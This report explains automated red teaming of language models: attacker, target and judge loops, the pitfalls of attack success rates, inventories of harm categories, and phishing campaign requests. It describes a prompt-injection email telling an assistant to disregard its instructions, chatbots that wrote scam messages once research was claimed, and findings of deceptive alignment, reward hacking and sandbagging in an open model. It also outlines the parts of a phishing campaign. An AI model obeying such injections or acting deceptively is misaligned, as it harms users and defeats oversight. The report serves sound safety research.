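# The kinds of harmful request that automated red teaming finds, and how sorting them guides repair

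## How automated red teaming works

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. To attack a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a tester usually sends text requests and looks for replies that the developer does not want the model to give, such as a usable scam message or a stranger's phone number. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes the requests and another program grades the replies, so a single test can include hundreds of thousands of requests.

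Testing by hand is expensive and misses problems. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took down within 16 hours in 2016 because users had provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Automated testing can also miss problems, but it can check many more cases at low cost.

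### The loop

The AI model under test is the target model. The attacker model writes the test requests, and the judge, either a classifier or another language model, decides whether the target's reply was harmful. One round goes like this:

1. A person or a model sets a goal, for example to obtain a message that impersonates a bank.
2. The attacker model turns the goal into a request.
3. The target model replies.
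4. The judge compares the reply with the goal and gives a score, either a plain yes or no or a point on a scale.
5. The score goes back to the attacker model and shapes its next request.

In the fifth step, the results of earlier attempts guide later ones. In the simplest version, the operator copies requests that worked into the attacker's instructions as seed prompts, which are examples that start or steer its search. An attacker model can also repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the target's refusals. In the most involved version, training changes the attacker itself. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a training loop that adjusts the attacker after each round, using the scores of attempts that share a goal.

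### What each part needs, and how it fails

The goals used in red teaming have to be actually harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the 160 supposedly harmful requests of a large earlier study and found some as mild as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had interpreted them as a sign of weak safeguards.

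The attacker model needs a written goal and, to improve, a record of earlier attempts. It typically produces too narrow a range of attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes attackers that either repeat known strategies or produce novel ones that do not work. Perez and colleagues add that an attacker model inherits the biases of its training text, so some subjects come up far more often than others, and a failure that appears only a few times in testing may be common in actual use. The attacker may also refuse to write the attack. *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated system that attacks several models at once, discards drafts that open like refusals.

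The operator has to fix the target model's settings as well as the request. These settings are the standing instructions that come before the conversation and the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At most temperatures, the model can refuse a request once and answer it fully the next time. It also matters whether the target is a bare model or a finished product with filters around it. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks on the model alone may not carry over to the product.

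The judge is the weakest part. It needs the reply, preferably the request too, and a criterion that fits the goal, since a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) assumes that a fitting judge will be available for every new goal at test time. Even a fitting judge makes mistakes, and no standard correction will work for every test, because some judges mostly raise false alarms and others mostly miss harm. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, human annotators checked 500 verdicts and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found the opposite pattern: among 270 replies, the judge missed 26 subtle harms and raised about ten false alarms.

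*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the harshest audit so far, compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, little better than chance. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, especially plain refusals. Earlier checks on ordinary test sets had found high agreement between judges and people. But an attacker's search collects flagged replies, so the sample fairly represents the replies that the loop rewards. The audit also followed several attacks as they optimised their requests and found no clear rise in how harmful people rated the replies. Some of the apparent progress may therefore consist of finding replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

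A vote among several judges corrects some errors but not all. *AutoRISE* counts a success only if at least two of three judges agree on it, which removes errors made by only one judge. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to describe this method at scale. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they also used Gopher as the attacker. For the judge, they trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive remarks, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

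The attacker's first instruction was the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no mention of harm, and the model continued the list. The researchers collected half a million different questions this way and put them to the chatbot. The judge classed the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as offensive, though only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves. The researchers then steered the attacker towards harder questions, first with seed prompts and further training on its successes, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the attacker earns a reward for every offensive reply. Reinforcement learning pushed the failure rate above 40% in its most aggressive setting. It also produced a set of questions of which 78% contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked well and the attacker kept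 repeating the question.

To avoid reading 18,444 failures one by one, the researchers used a computer to group the questions that had produced them. They represented each word as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each question, so that questions with similar words lie close together. Then they applied k-means, an algorithm that starts from a chosen number of centre points (here 100), assigns every question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. One group held questions that invited the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, and the chatbot accepted the premise. It gave vulgar answers to other groups of questions, about embarrassing moments or favourite things. The groups pointed to a repair, which was to add more examples, in the training data or in the chatbot's instructions, of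 a speaker who rejects a premise or declines to answer.

Offensive language was only the first harm on their list. For leaked training data they replaced the classifier with a rule that flagged any reply containing 13 consecutive words from the training text, and found 1,709 such replies to the same half million questions. For contact details they had the attacker write questions that asked for them, and searched the replies for the right patterns of digits and symbols:

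| Detail sought | Replies containing one | Distinct items | Of these, in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| E-mail address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |

Most of these items were made up, and all but one of the 32 Social Security numbers looked fake. The phone numbers were the more practical problem, because the chatbot sometimes gave out a real hospital's number as its own or cited a real suicide helpline in the wrong context.

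Finding bias required a different method, because bias shows only across many replies. The attacker separately generated names of social groups and questions with a blank for a group's name, and the researchers compared how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. It was offensive most often about majority groups such as white men, which the researchers attributed to the wording of its instructions. They also found that, over a whole conversation, the chatbot was more likely to be offensive if it had already been offensive.

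A classifier counted the offensive replies, so the counts include its errors. The target was a research chatbot from 2022, so the percentages are of little use for judging current models. The design has lasted better, though its starting point has changed the most. Perez and colleagues mostly asked ordinary questions and looked for bad answers. Later systems often start from a harmful goal, in which case the requests themselves need sorting.

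### Harm category, tactic and route

A harmful request's harm category is the kind of harm requested, such as fraud or disinformation. Its tactic is how its author words or frames it to get a harmful reply, whatever the harm. Its route to the model is either the user typing it or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads and meant to divert the system from its user's task.

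Bullwinkel and colleagues give an example that shows all three. An assistant summarises a user's e-mail. A scammer sends that user a message with a hidden instruction, which tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and to display a malicious link. Suppose that the link leads to a fake login page. The harm category is then phishing (deceiving people into handing over passwords or money), the tactic is the order to disregard earlier instructions, and the route is prompt injection. Each label can change while the other two stay put:

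| Case | Harm category | Tactic | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scammer's e-mail | Phishing | Order to disregard instructions | Prompt injection |
| The hidden text asks for a false claim about an election | Disinformation | Order to disregard instructions | Prompt injection |
| The hidden text poses as a notice from the IT department | Phishing | False authority | Prompt injection |
| A user asks a chatbot for the lure directly | Phishing | Order to disregard instructions | User's message |

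Some test sets distinguish the method of an attack from the harm it aims to cause. *AutoRISE* starts with nine attack techniques and eight harm categories, which makes 72 possible pairs. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, includes phishing and false claims among its goals, and *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) records the route and the objective of each attack separately. Separate labels are useful because a defence often addresses only one of them. An assistant that stops obeying text inside e-mails has closed one route, but it may write a phishing message for its own user as readily as before.

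Researchers don't use consistent terms for attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed more than twenty public collections of prompt injections and found no standard set of attack categories in any of them. Their own scheme, which is close to the one above, separates an attack's goal, how its text is constructed, how it is delivered and how it was found. They call an injection "direct" when a user types an instruction that overrides the application's own, a case this report classes under the user's message. They use "jailbreak" for an attack on the model's safety training that aims at content the model would otherwise refuse; it can overlap with an injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "tactic" for a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and "technique" for the means.

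### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a red-teaming test is the attack success rate, the share of attacks whose replies the judge counts as harmful. If the judge flags 30 replies to 200 attacks, the rate is 15%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out, however, that published rates usually count goals instead of attacks, and that many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a paper on an attacker model of the same name, counts successes by scenario in one comparison and by attempt in another.

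The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than any other factor. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which the new method scored 89% with 392 replies per request to choose from, and the old one scored 31% with a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to the model Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 83% without any jailbreak method.

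Readers also can't use the formula to convert one study's rate into another's. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate on one benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Presumably some attacks hardly ever work however often one repeats them, while others work quickly, and a single average doesn't show this difference.

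The target's environment matters about as much. VentureBeat, citing the documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported that prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge that scores the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had worked out their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also ran eight judges on identical replies. For Llama 3's replies, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, compared with 5.0% from a human annotator's labels. For one judge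 that scores replies from 1 to 5, counting only 5s as successes, instead of scores of 3 and above, cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two judges disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. One had missed 14 harmful replies to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news, and the other had flagged refusals as harmful, mostly because the requests concerned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, and the gap the first judge found between the models could be chance, but the reasons for the disagreement are clear, and they make it hard to compare rates for disinformation with rates for violence.

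It does not help to insist on a single judge of known accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case of two systems that each give a harmful reply to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected rate is

expected rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time. If the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, that system appears to fail 46% of the time. If the judge flags 90% of the second system's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, that system appears to fail 60% of the time, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for the judge's errors to be reported separately for each system.

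Comparisons are more reliable within one test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a benchmark of prompt injections on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Comparing that 0.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% would mix different numbers of attempts and make the ratio between the models' rates look like 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

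## The kinds of harmful request that automated attackers produce

Automated attackers ask for insults, drug recipes, ransomware and much else, but in most tests someone has chosen the subject beforehand. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises, 190 of them automated, and concluded that an exercise's instructions limit which harms it can reveal. They add that nearly all the automated methods fix the harmful requests in advance and vary only the search. A list of the requests that attackers produce therefore partly reflects what people chose to test.

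### Who chooses the subject

The simplest way to choose the subject of each attack is to write a goal for it. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes automated attackers that start from policy guidelines, trending topics and problems that staff had already escalated. Other systems give the attacker thousands of harmful requests, and it finds which ones succeed. Even without a list, the judge affects which harms the attacker pursues, because the attacker is rewarded only for harms that the judge detects.

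*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) left the attacker's choice of subject almost open. The researchers trained a small attacker model, using as its reward the score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for marking replies as safe or harmful. Under an existing training method, the attacker converged on requests for how to find someone's home address, worded slightly differently each time. When the researchers retrained the target at intervals to refuse the attacks found so far, the attacker still produced requests about home addresses, but also leading questions about hurting people and about disliking another race. The classifier assigned the labels "privacy", "violent crimes" and "hate" afterwards. These examples don't show how common each kind of request was, and some of the attacker's tendencies may have come from its own earlier training.

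The wording of a goal also affects how many failures an attacker finds. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One attacker model used all 45 versions against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked how to make a particular poison. The broadest and narrowest versions both had higher success rates than the middle one. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. The five original sets came from exercises with human testers, so the results may differ for instructions written for machines. Still, a low success rate for a category may reflect the instructions as much as the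 target.

Outsiders cannot always check what an operator asked for, because some teams withhold their instructions to prevent misuse and others publish results without describing the instructions.

### An inventory

Most of the figures below come from four studies:

- Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, gave an attacker a large pool of harmful requests and sorted the successful ones by topic afterwards.
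- Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with requests from a fixed list of harms.
- Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for six kinds of misbehaviour in an open model.
- Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, tested AI agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as answering.

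In the last column, "emerged" means nobody named the category to the attacker, and "supplied" means the operator did. "From a pool" means the requests came ready-made, but the search determined how often each kind appeared. The form of request is what the published examples and category names suggest. A "fact" here includes a method for doing something.

| Harm category | Usual form of request | Studies and figures | Emerged or supplied |
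|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | A text, or a question that invites an insult | Perez and colleagues: 18,444 offensive replies to half a million questions. Yun and colleagues: a question about disliking another race. Franco: 27.4% success for insults and harassment on Fable 5.1 | Emerged in the first two, though the judge rewarded it; supplied in the third |
| Violence | A fact, an opinion or a violent scene | Yun and colleagues: a question about hurting people. Franco: 27.6% for violence and gore on Fable 5.1 | Emerged in the first; supplied in the second |
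| Illegal goods | A fact, such as a way to make a drug | Zymet and colleagues: 6.4% of successful requests concerned substance abuse | From a pool |
| Fraud and phishing | A text, such as a false letter, or a method | Zymet and colleagues: 18.0% fraud and cybercrime, 5.8% financial fraud. Franco: 26.7% for phishing and ransomware together on Opus 4.8 | From a pool; supplied |
| Hacking | Code or a method | Franco: 21.9% for exploit development on Opus 4.8, none on the two Fable models | Supplied |
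| Locating or exposing people | A fact | Yun and colleagues: repeated requests for home addresses. Zymet and colleagues: 7.8%. Perez and colleagues: thousands of replies with contact details | Emerged in the first; from a pool in the second; supplied in the third |
| Disinformation and propaganda | A text, such as an article | Zymet and colleagues: 14.5% medical misinformation. Franco: 21.7% for misinformation on Fable 5 | From a pool; supplied |
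| Self-harm and dangerous health advice | Advice to one person | Zymet and colleagues: 23.6% mental health | From a pool |
| Sexual harm | A text or a method | Franco: 10.8% for child safety on Opus 4.8, the highest of ten categories for that model | Supplied |
| Damage done by AI agents | An instruction to act | Wei and colleagues: 8 of 47 failures were misuse of tools. Kumar and colleagues: privacy risk score of 65% in a system of several agents | Supplied |

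The percentages measure different things, so they do not form a ranking. Zymet and colleagues report each topic's share of the successful requests, while Franco reports the percentage of attacks on each topic that succeeded. A topic can make up a large share of the successful requests because attacks on it often succeed or because the attacker tried it often.

Offensive remarks and requests to locate someone are the clearest cases that emerged without operators specifying them. Both fit into a single short question, and an ordinary classifier or pattern search can recognise both. There are no comparably clear cases for fraud, hacking or disinformation, where operators supplied either the category or the requests.

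### Where a search concentrates

The study by Zymet and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, gives the best view of what an attacker favours when it has a wide choice. Their pool contained 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, all collected from the internet. An earlier system had combined the two at random. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a small neural network that learns during the test. Each attempt goes as follows:

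1. The system draws 500 random combinations, each with one request and one tactic.
2. For each combination, the network estimates the chance of success, μ, and its own uncertainty about that estimate, σ.
3. The system draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and takes the combination with the highest score.
4. The attacker model writes an attack from that combination, and the test runs as usual up to the judge's verdict.
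5. The network learns from the result. A combination that has succeeded is not available again.

The spread in the third step gives untried combinations a chance. The operator can set it wide, so that the system keeps exploring, or narrow, so that the system soon concentrates on what has already worked. Zymet and colleagues call these settings "subtle" and "aggressive" respectively. In 10,000 attempts against Meta's Llama 3 70B, random pairing succeeded 876 times, the subtle setting 1,552 times and the aggressive setting 4,500 times. But the aggressive setting's successes used only 1,052 different requests, compared with 1,321 for the subtle setting.

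To see what the successful requests were about, the researchers grouped them by meaning with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. Unlike k-means, which Perez and colleagues used, HDBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance. It forms groups where many texts lie close together and can leave out stray texts. The researchers set the minimum group size at 15 and merged groups within a distance of 0.25 of each other.

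The subtle setting produced 14 groups, and the six largest held 76% of the successful requests. Mental health was the largest at 23.6%, and medical misinformation was third at 14.5%, so health topics made up at least 38% of the total, even without counting drugs. The aggressive setting produced 24 groups, which Zymet and colleagues attribute to its larger number of successes. Because the minimum group size is fixed, having more requests allows narrower topics to qualify as groups, so 24 groups need not mean more kinds of harm. The aggressive setting covered a similar range of harms but concentrated more heavily on medical and health topics.

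There are at least three possible reasons for that concentration. The pool may have held many health requests. The target may have refused them less often, since a question about coping with anxiety without a doctor looks much like an ordinary one. Or the judge, again Llama Guard 2, may have readily marked health advice as harmful. The first reason probably isn't the whole explanation, because both settings used the same pool, and the one that followed success more closely produced an even larger share of health requests. Someone would have to read the replies to distinguish the second reason from the third.

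The topic labels are also imprecise. The example Zymet and colleagues give for "financial fraud" is a request for information about a named investor's holdings, which most people would call a privacy matter. Anyone using each topic's share to set priorities would first need to read the requests in it.

The same attacker achieved 93.4% of 400 goals against Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but it had up to 150 attempts at each goal. The benchmark supplied the goals, so the figure doesn't show which harms the attacker tends to target when it sets its own.

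### Ten categories, three models

A fixed list of requests lets researchers compare harms under the same conditions, though it cannot show which harms an attacker would choose. Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

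The table pools Franco's counts for the two attack methods used on all three models. One method repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's replies, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion.

| Category | Subcategories | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social: bias, insults, hate speech | 4 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy and data | 5 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
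| Physical safety: dangerous instructions, self-harm, drugs | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criminal and economic: fraud, white-collar crime | 5 | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity: malware, exploits, phishing | 7 | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics: disinformation, propaganda, election interference | 6 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Content and culture: sexual content, gore | 4 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
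| Intellectual property | 4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Decisions and cognition: medical, legal and financial advice, manipulation | 8 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 5 | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

No category is the weakest for all three models. Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety and cybersecurity, while Fable 5.1 did worst on crime and social harms, and its cybersecurity rate was low. Part of the difference may be because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Comparisons within a single column avoid that problem.

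Results also vary widely within categories. For Fable 5, the information category was at 3.8% overall, but its misinformation subcategory reached 21.7%, the worst result of the three models. For Fable 5.1, the psychological manipulation subcategory reached 45.6%, compared with an average of 9.5% for its category.

Attacks in the subcategory "phishing/ransomware" succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8, three times in all against Fable 5 and never against Fable 5.1. The subcategory combines two different tasks. A phishing message is persuasive writing, while ransomware is a program that locks a victim's files, and a model could refuse one more reliably than the other. The request that Franco prints from this subcategory is for ransomware, so the 26.7% may have little to do with phishing.

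Medical, legal and financial advice, together with its related subcategories, accounts for about a fifth of all the requests. This category produced the most successful attacks against Fable 5.1, at 303, but crime had a higher success rate, with 275 successes. Because the categories differ in size, a developer who ranked them by number of failures would work on advice before crime, while ranking them by rate would reverse the order.

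### Misbehaviour by the model, and damage by agents

Some red teaming looks for harms that no user has to request. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for six kinds of failure:

- Reward hacking: meeting the measure by which a task is scored without doing the task.
- Deceptive alignment: behaving well only under apparent supervision.
- Data exfiltration: disclosing private or restricted information, or inventing realistic examples of it.
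- Sandbagging: deliberately performing below ability.
- Inappropriate tool use: going beyond what the model is authorised to do.
- Chain-of-thought manipulation: giving reasoning that looks plausible and is unsound or misleading.

Wei and colleagues' system starts with seed prompts and writes separate instructions for each category. It then alters the resulting attacks over several rounds, for example by changing words or context, and keeps those that score higher or add something new. A detector checks the replies for telltale words, similarity in meaning to known failures, and odd behaviour such as unusual length. The researchers also required coverage of at least 0.8, meaning that at least five of the six categories had to contain an attack above the detection threshold.

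The search found 47 failures that experts confirmed. Deceptive alignment accounted for 11, reward hacking for 10, tool use for 8, data exfiltration for 7, sandbagging for 6 and chain-of-thought manipulation for 5. The researchers rated 21 of the 47 as severe and counted 12 as new patterns. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12 failures, ready-made templates found 18, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker, found 23.

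Wei and colleagues also ran the search with one part removed at a time, a procedure called ablation:

| Version | Failures found | Categories reached | New patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 47 | 6 | 12 |
| No requirement for variety | 39 | 4 | 6 |
| No requirement for coverage | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| No limit on the number of attacks | 52 | 6 | 13 |
| No category-specific instructions | 31 | 6 | 8 |
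| No check for similar meaning | 42 | 5 | 11 |
| No check for telltale words | 39 | 6 | 9 |
| No alteration of earlier attacks | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| No collected seed prompts | 28 | 4 | 6 |

The third row matters most for an inventory because, without the coverage requirement, the search found almost as many failures as before, but all in two categories. An attacker that reports no failures of some kind may therefore have concentrated on other kinds. Removing the limit of 1,000 attacks added only five failures and cut the number found per attack to about a quarter.

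These results warrant some caution. The researchers also built the system up step by step, and the version before the last step lacked only the alteration of earlier attacks, so it should match the eighth row of the table. For that version they report 42 failures across all six categories and a detector accuracy of 76%, but the ablation gives 35 failures across five categories and an accuracy of 88%. The counts are also small, and the main results concern one model.

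Automated attackers usually instruct agents to take an action. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated services that test agents, distinguishes an attack's objective, the surface through which it reaches the agent, and the text submitted.

Kumar and colleagues, of the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested an AI restaurant receptionist and an AI stock adviser, running each on four models. They chose seven risk domains in advance, including privacy, tool misuse and access control, and generated 120 scenarios for each domain. They report an average risk of 56.25% for governance (pursuing a stand-in measure instead of the intended goal), 65% for privacy in the system with several agents, and up to 85% for manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

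For each scenario, a judge answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about what the agent did wrong. The score is the share of yes answers, plus a small addition for findings that a person has confirmed, so it is not an attack success rate. Kumar and colleagues replaced any scenario that drew no worrying reply from a GPT-4 agent that had strong safety guidelines. The remaining scenarios had already worked to some degree on another system, which probably raised the scores.

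### Phishing and disinformation campaigns

No study in the inventory shows an attacker asking for a phishing or disinformation campaign unprompted. The nearest cases are the fraud and medical misinformation groups of Zymet and colleagues, but those requests came from the pool, and the printed examples ask for a set of instructions and an article, not a campaign. Wei and colleagues' six categories include neither phishing nor disinformation. One of their cases involved social engineering (deception that exploits people's trust), but the attacker used it on the model to obtain invented personal data.

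This is weak evidence that attackers would never learn to ask for detailed plans. Few experiments let the attacker choose the subject, and those few use rewards that favour simpler requests. The attacker of Yun and colleagues earned as much for a one-line question as for a request for a detailed plan if the classifier rated the replies equally likely to be harmful, so the reward did not encourage it to ask for plans. A classifier trained on abusive or openly criminal language might also give a low score to a phishing plan written like an office memo.

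### Single items and campaigns

Most requests in the inventory are for a single item, such as a fact, a text or a piece of code. A campaign request is for a plan that coordinates several steps or messages. A phishing plan, for example, could cover whom to approach, in what order, with which messages, and what to do about the people who reply. The two kinds of request differ in what the reply has to contain, regardless of how long the request or conversation is.

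Kumar and colleagues classify a fifth of their scenarios as complex multi-step campaigns, but by "campaign" they mean the attack on the agent, not what the attacker requests. In one of their illustrations, a user takes several steps to request a single item, first asking for help finding contact information and later demanding every customer's e-mail address.

Requests that are each harmless can combine into a harmful campaign. Suppose someone asks for an outline of a company's departments, a reminder that an account needs renewing, a sign-in page and a mailing schedule. The company's own IT staff might want all four. They become a phishing campaign if the sender is an impostor and the page collects passwords, but none of the requests has to mention either fact.

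Disinformation can even be made of true parts. Ten short comments against a new road, each in a different style, express opinions that anyone may hold. If one person posts them under ten names, readers will overestimate how many neighbours object. Checking each comment for false statements won't reveal the deception, because it lies in who wrote them.

A judge that grades replies one at a time would mark all ten comments as harmless and record no successful attack. To detect the plan, it needs to process the parts together, with some information about their purpose. Kumar and colleagues have their judge score the agent's whole series of responses, which helps within one conversation but not when the requests arrive in separate conversations or from separate accounts.

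Refusing the parts would not solve the problem, because it would also turn away IT departments and people who run newsletters. This over-refusal would be hard to avoid if a filter checked each message only in isolation.

Campaign requests are also hard to sort by harm. On Franco's list, a plan for a phishing campaign could fall under fraud, phishing and ransomware, or the tracking of individuals, depending on which part the person sorting it noticed first. If similar plans are put in different categories, each category will have a few odd cases, and nobody will see that the target is generally vulnerable to requests to plan deception.

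## Requests to design a phishing campaign

Phishing is deceiving people into handing over passwords or money. In generic phishing, everyone gets the same message, while in spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or a small group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of tailoring: messages that use little or no personal information, messages based on where someone works or studies, and messages that mention a person's latest projects and collaborators.

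### The parts of a campaign

Unlike a request for a single phishing e-mail, a campaign request also covers the work before and after the message. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that did nearly all of this work by itself. It searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, generated and sent an e-mail, and recorded who clicked. In the table below, "pretext" means the story that makes a message appear legitimate, as defined in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026).

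| Part | What the plan has to settle | Counterpart in marketing | Counterpart in authorised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Whom to write to, and what to find out about them | Choosing an audience | Choosing which staff to test |
| Pretext | Who claims to be writing, and why | An occasion for writing, under the company's own name | An invented sender and story |
| Message | Wording, tone and the action requested | The same | The same |
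| Delivery | Sender's address, link, web page and timing | A mailing service and a sales page | A training platform and a page that explains the exercise |
| Results | Who clicked, and what to change next time | Click rates for different versions | Click rates for groups of staff |

Designing a phishing campaign involves much the same work as honest marketing, apart from the false identity, and authorised phishing training includes that too. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, used a simulated phishing campaign inside a professional services firm to study AI personalisation, which is useful to both marketers and criminals.

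Two phishing requests can also have little in common. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) draws on 23 earlier papers to sort spear phishing by seven kinds of deception, such as tempting offers, false alarms and romantic interest, and by five kinds of personal detail, such as location and recent events. A test of only fake bank alerts would cover very few of the 35 possible combinations.

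Building the web page behind the link is a separate technical task. *PhishGen* (2026) reports that 38.7% of the phishing websites generated by 14 models worked, meaning that they captured and stored what a visitor entered. Of 64 real phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use, 57.8% worked, though three of the models had a higher rate. A judge that reads the code without running it could easily count broken sites as successes, so an attack success rate for this task may overstate how often a criminal would get a working site.

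### An exercise and a theft

Suppose two people ask a model to plan a phishing campaign against the same company's staff. One works in the company's security department and is preparing an awareness exercise with management's permission. The other wants to steal passwords. Both ask which departments to include, what pretext would suit them, what the message should ask for, when to send it and how to count the clicks.

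A real exercise shows what else the first request might contain. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* as part of the regular phishing training at a German university. The administration and the staff council had approved the training, and employees were briefed a week before the first e-mail. The messages came from a platform the university already used for such training, and its mail filter let them through. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise, and all participants were debriefed at the end.

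| Evidence | Exercise | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A named office has approved it | None, or a claim that nobody can check |
| Mail filter | The company's administrator lets the messages through | The messages have to get past the filter |
| After a click | A page explains the exercise | A page stores the password |
| Afterwards | Debriefing and results for groups | Use or sale of the accounts |

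The most useful evidence is what happens after a click, because that changes what the model has to supply. If the reply explains how to store passwords and use them before anyone notices, the judge has good grounds to call it harmful, whatever reason the user gave. A user's claim that the campaign was approved is much weaker evidence, since anyone can write one. In tests described below, Reuters reporters found that several chatbots refused to write scam messages, then wrote them once the reporters mentioned research.

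A thief can also leave out the incriminating part of his request by asking for a phishing exercise, including a page that explains the exercise, and then replacing that page himself. His request may match a security department's word for word, in which case no judge can tell the two apart by reading them. Heiding and colleagues similarly point out that a good phishing e-mail differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent.

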